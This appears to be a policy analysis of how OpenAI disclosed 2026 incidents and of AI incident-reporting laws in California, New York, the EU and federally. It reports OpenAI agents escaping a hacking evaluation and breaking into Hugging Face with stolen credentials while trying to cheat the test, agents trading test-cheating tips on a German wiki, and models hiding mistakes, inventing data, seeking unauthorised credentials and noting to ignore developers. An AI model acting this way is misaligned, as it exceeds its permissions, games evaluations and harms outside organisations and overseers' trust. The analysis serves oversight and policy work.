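In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. While looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

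Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already gone to the local police, as Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. Its first account left out several earlier warnings. Most of them appear in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picks out another from the technical report that OpenAI released with it:

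- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** after an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it had found and let testing resume.
- **10 to 13 July:** the agents attacked Hugging Face.
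- **19 July:** another alert led OpenAI to investigate the agents.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected their activity with the attack on Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore disclosed its responsibility one day after discovering it, which is fast. The disclosure came eight weeks after the first warning in late May, but counting from then is harsh because OpenAI had no outside victim to notify before July. Still, the company concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not have this information, although it existed inside OpenAI.

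OpenAI also needed help to work out what had happened. It contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack, apparently as a possible victim, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials it had found while investigating its own agents. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. The July announcement by OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally, and separately credited Hugging Face with stopping it. Both statements are accurate, but they do not explain how the two companies made the connection.

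OpenAI titled that announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which obscures who attacked whom. The company was much franker in the text, where it named one of the models involved and said the models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. On 28 July it added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

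Disclosure exposed OpenAI to demands from Hugging Face and scrutiny from state officials. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Hugging Face wanted $100mn of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* said that fifteen American states had told the company to preserve evidence and that California's attorney general had reportedly opened an investigation.

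Silence would have been very risky, though, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and the police had a complaint. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part but might have been less generous if he had learned of OpenAI's role from the police.

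### The terms of the outside review

No outsider is known to have investigated the forum breach. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and let in researchers from two nonprofits: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. They could publish a general description of the terms they worked under, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

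The right to redact therefore seems to have done little harm in this case. The review's scope was a bigger limitation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week, and left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and how OpenAI had investigated. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

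They could therefore tell the public a lot about what the agents had done, including that about 700 of them took part in the attack, but very little about what people at OpenAI had known. OpenAI is the only source for its account of the warnings in May, June and July. Nobody can judge whether a company disclosed promptly without knowing when it found out.

Some critics thought the terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that its staff would want to keep that access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage.

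Wijk and colleagues were more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and seeing value in bringing in outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating. Krueger's objection could apply here too, since researchers who hope to return have a reason to be polite. But the researchers' report was unflattering to OpenAI's models and stated its own limits at the top. METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants these investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were running.

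### The German wiki

While OpenAI was answering questions about Hugging Face, it knew of another case it had not announced. Earlier in 2026, its agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a German website about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Counts of the agents' contributions range from more than 15,000 to about 18,000.

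The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the deleted pages and published its findings on 4 September. Reuters reported the story the same day, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The researchers had noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki. They inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

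That was circumstantial, but unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan reports that OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. The Next Web reports instead that OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

Neither denial answers the accusation. Executives could have told people to say nothing even if the lawyers behaved properly, and a company can investigate an incident thoroughly without disclosing it. The employees' claim remains unproven because it is anonymous, and OpenAI may have denied it more fully elsewhere. The delay is better established. OpenAI's statement did not say when the company had learned of the incident, and it gave reasons for not announcing it.

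The main reason was that OpenAI had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had acted against human intentions, rather than as a security incident. It had treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because the agents had broken into a company's systems, whereas the agents on the wiki had used a site that anyone could edit. OpenAI said that the episode resembled cases of misalignment it had already shared, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

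This argument has some merit, because OpenAI's August report had described agents finding unauthorised ways to communicate during training, so the type of behaviour was already public. But the report did not mention the wiki. The wiki's moderators had a more practical interest in the matter than researchers did, because they had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. OpenAI could have told them who was responsible without publishing anything, but there is no report that it did.

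OpenAI did tell one authority, the European Commission, about the wiki. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told a regulator about something it was keeping from the public. If it arrived later, press coverage may have prompted both the report and the public disclosure.

The company was also less open with Congress. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer. In its public update of 28 July, OpenAI had said it knew of no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the attack on Hugging Face. That could be true even if the company already knew about the wiki, since editing an open website is much less serious than breaking into a company. But readers of the update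 would not have learned about the wiki incident from it.

### Hacktron and the recording device

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's public community forum, a customer website unrelated to the staff forum breached in 2023. From there they took over an employee's account and reached the company's internal code. According to Plumb, the same weakness could have let an attacker take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who had logged in to the forum. The researchers said they could theoretically have used such accounts to reach data including Slack messages and emails.

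A malicious intruder could thus have read staff discussions, as in the original breach more than three years earlier. Hacktron instead reported the problem to OpenAI, which confirmed about 14 hours later that it had fixed its part. The public learned the details from Hacktron's blog post. OpenAI did not respond to Plumb's request for comment before publication.

By contrast, researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. The two accounts may concern different people and different flaws. A company might well respond faster to someone who has just submitted a proposed change to its internal code than to someone with a less dramatic report.

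In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a hidden recording device in a conference room used by executives. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with planting it. According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, he had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and no court has ruled on the charge.

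OpenAI handled this case very differently from the 2023 breach. It presumably gave investigators evidence, since the charging document includes images from surveillance video of the conference room. Its spokesperson also cited recent events as proof that the security programme was "doing its job".

OpenAI may have learned from the criticism of its earlier silence, but the cases differ in other ways. In 2023 its executives knew of no foreign connection, while in 2026 the company had a suspect on its own staff and, if the filing is right, signs of a foreign connection. Once prosecutors filed charges, it also could not keep the matter private. Its real choice was whether to cooperate with the authorities.

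### The misalignment reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, eleven days after confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI published rules for announcing similar cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour by its models. OpenAI published the first six reports with it.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed limit. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice before it finishes investigating, but it can also delay details for security or legal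 reasons, or to give someone time to fix a flaw.

OpenAI's criteria for disclosure are less strict than its deadlines. The company says it will favour transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies, researchers and regulators. For now, its own staff decide which incidents qualify. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers' decision to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership.

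That route would not have helped much with the wiki if the employees' account to Reuters is true. They said executives wanted silence, so an appeal to senior leadership could go to the same people. The framework gives no outsider a vote on whether to publish.

The first six reports concerned these kinds of behaviour:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including directions to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected notes.
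- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looked for credentials that it had no permission to use, and later made up earnings figures.
- Models put data and an image on public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged answers.
- Agents working together posted a workbook publicly, despite instructions to use only local files.

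OpenAI says it observed these cases in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI discovered some incidents months after they happened. Late discovery also weakens any deadline that starts when someone flags a case, because a company that monitors its models poorly can meet every deadline and still publish a year late.

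Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard, and that it hoped to inform future regulation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should extend existing laws to cover such events.

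Under the framework, the wiki incident would qualify as misalignment, but it affected another organisation's website, and OpenAI generally puts complex cases involving third parties on the slowest track. OpenAI could therefore have waited weeks to announce it without breaking the rules, though it could also have chosen to issue a preliminary notice.

The framework would not cover a theft like the one in 2023, because a person broke into the forum and no model misbehaved. An employee who flagged such a breach would be using a procedure meant for something else, and neither deadline would apply. The framework could cover an intrusion only if one of OpenAI's models carried it out or helped with it against instructions. The company would then have promised to publish a theft of its research by its own model, but it could still keep the same theft by a person secret.

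### Harm, law or exposure

The known cases, including the forum breach, compare as follows.

| Incident | People affected | Who found it | Whom OpenAI told | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum breach, early 2023 | None known outside OpenAI | Unknown | Staff and board, in 2023 | The New York Times, in July 2024 |
| ChatGPT leak, March 2023 | ChatGPT users | Users | The public, within four days | Users, then OpenAI |
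| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Users of the developer website | Mixpanel | The public, a day after receiving the data | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face and some account holders elsewhere | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the cause | Hugging Face and the public, within a day of tracing it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki, 2026 | The wiki's moderators | OpenAI, on an unknown date, and outside researchers | The European Commission, on an unknown date | Researchers and Reuters |
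| Hacktron, July 2026 | An OpenAI employee, and potentially forum users | Hacktron | No known announcement before Hacktron's | Hacktron |
| First six framework reports, September 2026 | Possibly a few users | OpenAI | The public, on 16 September | OpenAI |
| Recording device, October 2026 | OpenAI executives | OpenAI | Presumably federal investigators; the public, in October | OpenAI and the Justice Department |

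Harm to outsiders explains most of OpenAI's choices about which incidents to announce. It promptly announced the three that clearly harmed customers or another company, and kept quiet about the forum and the wiki, where the harm to outsiders was small or absent. But it also announced the recording device and the six cases of misalignment, which did outsiders little or no known harm. The explanation therefore fits five of seven incidents, counting the misalignment cases as one and leaving out Hacktron, because researchers who find a flaw usually publish it themselves.

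The likelihood of exposure explains equally well why OpenAI disclosed some incidents but not the theft from the forum. Users had already seen the ChatGPT leak, Mixpanel and Hugging Face had their own reasons to speak, and prosecutors were about to make the recording device public, whereas OpenAI could reasonably expect to keep the forum theft secret. The six reports do not fit this explanation, because OpenAI could probably have hidden most of those incidents. The wiki does not fit either. A company that was carefully estimating its chance of being caught would have disclosed that incident before others did, because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public website and about half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

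OpenAI may have misjudged the risk. It may also have thought that the news would be unusually damaging during the Hugging Face affair. Under the cost model above, that would make silence attractive even when exposure was fairly likely.

Legal duty explains much less. It can't account for most of the announcements, because the duties in these cases were mostly to tell a regulator or the people affected, which a company could do without a public announcement. OpenAI told the public about the ChatGPT leak but, according to the Italian authority, didn't tell the regulator. In the wiki case, it sent a report to the European Commission, possibly before it told the public anything, and the law may well have prompted that report.

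The benefit to OpenAI may help explain why it disclosed some incidents. The six reports let the company answer criticism over the wiki and influence future rules with little damage to its reputation, since none of the incidents was very serious. The recording device incident let it show that its security worked. In October 2024 it had also voluntarily disclosed a failed attack in which a group it suspected of being based in China sent malicious emails to its employees. The newsletter thezvi quotes another voluntary account, from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by an internal model that had solved a famous mathematical problem. That achievement probably made the fault easier to admit.

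This is weak evidence. Coin tosses would match OpenAI's decisions in at least five of the seven cases 23 per cent of the time (29 of 128 possible sequences), so it would not be surprising for one of two explanations to do that well by luck. Harm and exposure are also hard to separate, because people who suffer a breach often notice it.

An incident that harmed outsiders without their knowledge would help show whether harm or exposure better explains OpenAI's disclosures. Announcing it would suggest harm was the reason, while hiding it would suggest exposure was. The closest example comes from the Hugging Face incident, when the agents entered accounts on other services. In two of the first four accounts, they only read data, so the owners might never have noticed. OpenAI disclosed those cases and said it was notifying the services. This supports the harm explanation, but by then outside advisers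 were already examining the agents' records, and Hugging Face was pressing for copies.

A larger problem is that the table includes only incidents that somebody revealed. Any incidents that OpenAI has kept hidden are missing, and those that would count most against it are the least likely to appear. There is some evidence that AI agents misbehave much more often than individual announcements suggest. A May 2026 METR report on risks from models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. There is no comparable count of human intruders. The forum breach stayed hidden from the public for over a year even though OpenAI's whole staff had heard about it, so a breach known only to a few executives could stay hidden for much longer.

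## Would the same breach have to be reported today?

The same breach probably would not have to be reported today. Since 2023, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, but these laws mainly concern harm done by AI models and theft of model weights. California's law would not require OpenAI to report that an intruder had copied discussions from its internal forum, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, almost certainly would not either. The European rules are vague enough that a cautious company might report the theft anyway. A US federal rule on cyberattacks could eventually cover such a breach, but it is not yet in force.

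These answers assume that, as The New York Times reported in 2024, an outsider read staff messages and took details of OpenAI's designs, but took no model weights or customer information.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI treats itself as one of them. Such a company must report any "critical safety incident" involving these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

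- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

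The forum breach fits none of these. The intruder is not known to have accessed any weights, nobody was injured, and no model misbehaved.

The item about catastrophic risk comes closest to covering the breach, because it includes damage to property as well as harm to people. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The law covers intangible property, which could include trade secrets, and a leading laboratory's best methods may now be worth more than $1 billion. But the damage has to come from something a model does, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Theft by a person does not count, however valuable the secrets. The law also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

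SB 53 would not require a report of most thefts of weights either. If someone copied the weights of OpenAI's strongest model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft under this item until it led to a death or injury. OpenAI would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, OpenAI would have to report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. Even that deadline comes too late to prevent the first injury, because a theft of weights only becomes a critical safety incident once someone has been hurt.

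That is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained that governments need to hear about such incidents so that they can intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". SB 53 can provide early warning when a model deceives its developer, because such incidents must be reported even if nobody has been harmed, but it provides little early warning of thefts. The law's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes loss of property.

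The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no stated fine. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If one unit in the cost model above is worth $10 million, the maximum fine raises the penalty for concealment from 15 to 15.1 and lowers the chance of exposure at which concealment stops being the better choice from 0.440 to 0.438.

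The definition of a critical safety incident may also be slow to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not to this one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments align the act with California's law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, though large developers have the heaviest duties.

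The two states' reports contain the same information. For New York, the insurance publisher IRMI lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model used inside the company. The amendments follow SB 53 closely, so New York's definition of a critical safety incident very likely leaves out stolen research too.

The main difference is that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), published in December 2025 before the final text, described the 72 hours as starting when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the final law works that way, a company that takes three weeks to determine this could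 still report on time. Lin and She's findings on suspicious discovery dates are a reason to worry about deadlines that start when a company chooses.

New York may be able to adjust its rules more easily than California, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make regulations. The department could use that power to clarify borderline cases, but it probably could not add stolen methods to a definition that the legislature had limited to weights.

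### The European Union's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed number of days. They must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where relevant to national authorities.

The fixed deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web correctly traced the 15-day and two-day deadlines to the Code, but Nolan attributed them to Article 55 itself. OpenAI has signed the Code in full. A provider that has not signed it still has to report promptly, but could argue about how many days that allows.

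Under the Code, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

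Whether the forum breach would have been a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code is a closer question than any raised by SB 53. The Code doesn't define the term but gives examples, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Its glossary says exfiltration happens when a model or an unauthorised person gains access to the model's weights "or associated assets" in secure storage, or moves them out of it.

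A regulator who wanted a report could first point to the term "associated assets", which the glossary doesn't define. A detailed account of how OpenAI designed and trained a model is arguably an asset associated with it. The glossary also clearly covers theft by humans, and nobody has to have been hurt. Even if the posts were not such assets, breaking into a company's messaging system is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense.

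OpenAI would have better arguments against having to report the breach. The five-day deadline applies only if the involvement of the company's model "(directly or indirectly) led to" the breach, and an intruder can read a forum without help from a model. The regulator could reply that the Code plainly covers the theft of a model's weights, even though the model is involved only as the thing stolen. That reasoning works for weights, but it is a stretch to say that a model is involved whenever someone steals a conversation about it. A forum open to employees is also not an obvious example of secure storage.

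The AI Act itself weakens the regulator's case. The Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, and the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to certain harms, such as death or serious damage to property. A break-in to a messaging system does not fit that definition well, so OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report it unless the posts contained something much closer to the model itself, such as a password to the system where OpenAI stored the weights.

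In practice the Commission might hear about such a breach anyway. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, although that episode does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky for a company to report a doubtful case.

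OpenAI has duties under the AI Act because it offers models in the EU, regardless of where its staff discuss them. The forum's location therefore would not help the company, though it probably did under the GDPR. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code.

Small changes to the facts would produce different results in California and Europe:

| Change to the 2023 facts | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
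|---|---|---|
| None: an outsider copies forum posts | No report | Probably no report |
| An outsider copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
| The stolen weights later lead to an injury | Report within 15 days of discovering this | Report already due after the theft |
| One of OpenAI's own models copies the posts against instructions | Report only if it deceived OpenAI in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Probably report within five days |

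### The unfinished federal rule

CIRCIA, the 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, is the federal law most likely to cover a theft of research. A substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems can be enough to require a report, regardless of what a model did or whose personal data leaked. A large theft of unpublished research might therefore qualify.

But more than four years after Congress passed the act, no company has to report anything under it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) blamed the delay on a missed statutory deadline and scheduling problems caused by a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at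 the White House* (2026). The review had not finished by 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the final rule will apply to OpenAI. The act can cover the information technology sector, but the agency decides which organisations within a sector have to report, and in October Paubox described the rule's scope as still open. If the rule includes AI developers, OpenAI could have to report a repeat of the 2023 breach within 72 hours. The company would still have to judge whether the incident was substantial, and it could argue that a forum breach that didn't disrupt its services was not.

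Congress could also change the rules for AI companies specifically, but has not. In June 2026 a member's office circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted the White House's approach without adding a federal reporting duty, American AI companies could have fewer duties than they do now. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

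SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal standard at least as strict as California's. A company that follows that standard does not need to comply separately with the state's reporting rules.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

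The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of these commitments covers reporting incidents to the government or the public, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

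The accord would have made little difference in 2023. Its controls cover what models can do, including whether they break into other systems, but not whether a person can break into the company's own systems. It provides for reporting bad news to the board, but OpenAI's executives told the board about the forum breach without any accord. An auditor might have found the breach in the company's records, but the published commitments would not have required the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

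### OpenAI's promise to check

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it intends to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The document describes how the company identifies incidents, investigates them and decides whether to tell outsiders. After an incident, OpenAI says, it will "analyze whether we have reporting obligations" and consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". If it finds that it has a duty to report, it promises to do so by the deadline.

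The commitment to do what the law requires adds little, since OpenAI has to do that anyway. The commitment to consider telling outsiders even when no law requires it goes further. But the framework includes no criteria for when outreach is advisable, no deadline for the decision, and no designated decision-maker. Executives could consider disclosure, decide against it as they did in 2023, and still meet the commitment.

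California might be able to enforce that promise. The document is the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish, and a large developer that violates its own framework can face the same fine of up to $1 million. The attorney general could perhaps sue if OpenAI skipped the analysis, but a poor decision would be much harder to challenge.

It is uncertain whether the framework's passage on reporting would apply to a theft by a person, because the passage is in a section about AI safety incidents. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, which it says "may cover certain cybersecurity incidents that are reportable". The framework names model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets to protect. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention unpublished research, the only thing the 2023 intruder is known to have taken.

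The rules and commitments compare as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Would it require a report on the 2023 facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in California | Theft of weights that causes death or injury, and three kinds of harm or deception involving models | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours | No |
| RAISE Act, in New York | Critical safety incident, very likely as in California | The state | 72 hours | Almost certainly not; starts on 1 January 2027 |
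| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach that involves a model | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Without undue delay; five days for such a breach under the Code | Probably not |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyberattack on an organisation the rule covers | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 72 hours | Not now; possibly once the rule is in force |
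| White House accord | None for incidents | The board committee receives internal reports | None for incidents | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | An incident that OpenAI considers reportable | Whoever the law names | As the law requires | No, but OpenAI might have to consider one |

### Reports the public never sees

Both the Californian and the European reports go to authorities, not to the public. Even if SB 53 had covered the forum breach, the public might still have first learned of it from the Times. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, so a reader might learn that someone had stolen a model's weights but not which company they were stolen from. The report must also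 leave out anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or security.

The office or the attorney general can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Had this been possible in 2023, investigators who knew more than OpenAI about foreign hackers could have learned of the breach. But sharing the report would have been optional, and the office or the attorney general would first have had to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

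A stock market listing could do more to inform the public than any of the AI laws. OpenAI is planning to sell shares, and once they trade publicly, the SEC's four-day rule would normally require the company to disclose material cyberattacks to the public. The rule could cover a theft of valuable research even if no model, injury or personal data was involved. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the theft was material.

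### Should stolen methods trigger a report?

The laws focus on the theft of model weights, but someone who steals a laboratory's methods can use those methods to build many models. After the wiki incident, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called for wider laws to deal with models that misbehave. A law that extended the reporting duty only to such models would still not cover a person's break-in to a staff forum.

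The best argument for requiring companies to report the theft of their methods is that they have little reason to do so voluntarily, because much of the benefit goes to other laboratories and the government.

A duty to report in confidence would bring most of that benefit without the publicity. It would also be fairer than letting each developer choose, because a company could report a theft without looking worse than competitors that hid theirs.

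Mandatory reporting is unlikely to overwhelm officials, because there are few AI companies. A law that covered every leaked message would produce a lot of trivial paperwork, since employees at these companies discuss research all day. But suppose ten developers each had 25 reportable intrusions a year and an official spent two days on each. That would take 500 working days, or between two and three full-time staff. These numbers are invented, but even ten times as many reports would be manageable for a state or federal agency. It is harder to say whether the agency could turn the reports into useful advice, which it would have to do for such a law to be worth its costs in Laube and Böhme's model.

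Reporting could overload companies more than officials. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one attack on an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. AI companies are heading towards the same problem. If a thief stole a model's weights and used them to injure someone, the developer could soon have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within five days and to California within 15 days. Amending each law separately to cover stolen research would make this worse. A single report accepted by all three jurisdictions would help, and SB 53's provision for equivalent federal standards is a small step towards one.

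Companies may also fear that their reports to the regulator will leak. A spy who obtained reports on stolen AI research could learn which companies had weak defences and which discoveries were already in circulation. Governments get hacked too, and the theft of Microsoft's database of software flaws shows the risk of keeping such information in one place. But a useful report need not contain the secrets themselves. OpenAI could have told the authorities when and how the intruder got in, and that the posts concerned model design, without describing the designs. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident. The details of the intrusion would still be sensitive until the company had fixed the weakness, so the agency would need good security.

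Writing a report probably takes little work compared with investigating a breach, which a careful company would do anyway. But a reporting duty can penalize careful monitoring, because a developer that watches its systems closely will find more thefts, and so have more to report, than one that barely checks. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by examining how well a company looks for intruders, but the White House accord does not call for its auditors to do that.

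The hardest part of requiring companies to report stolen secrets would be deciding what counts as one. Researchers still know a company's methods after they change jobs, and some methods that a company considers secret are already known elsewhere. If the law covered any unauthorised disclosure, a company might have to report an employee who sent a draft to outside researchers, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did. The company could then cite its duty to report to justify searching for leakers.

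A narrower rule could cover only break-ins in which the intruder obtained unpublished technical information that would materially help someone train a frontier model. The word "materially" would leave room for argument, but less than the Code's "associated assets" does. The company could report in confidence to an agency that specialises in investigating foreign hackers, which California's Office of Emergency Services does not. On the published facts, the 2023 breach might well have met that test, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the posts revealed.

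## Can staff at an AI company take a security concern outside it?

American law gives staff at an AI company some protection if they take evidence of a crime to the authorities, but almost none if they go to a newspaper or an outside safety group. So an OpenAI employee could probably have reported the forum breach to the FBI in 2023, even though the company's silence was probably legal. California and the European Union have since added protections for staff who warn about dangerous AI, but these would give little protection to someone worried about stolen research. A bill in Congress would protect that person much more.

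### An employee's options in 2023

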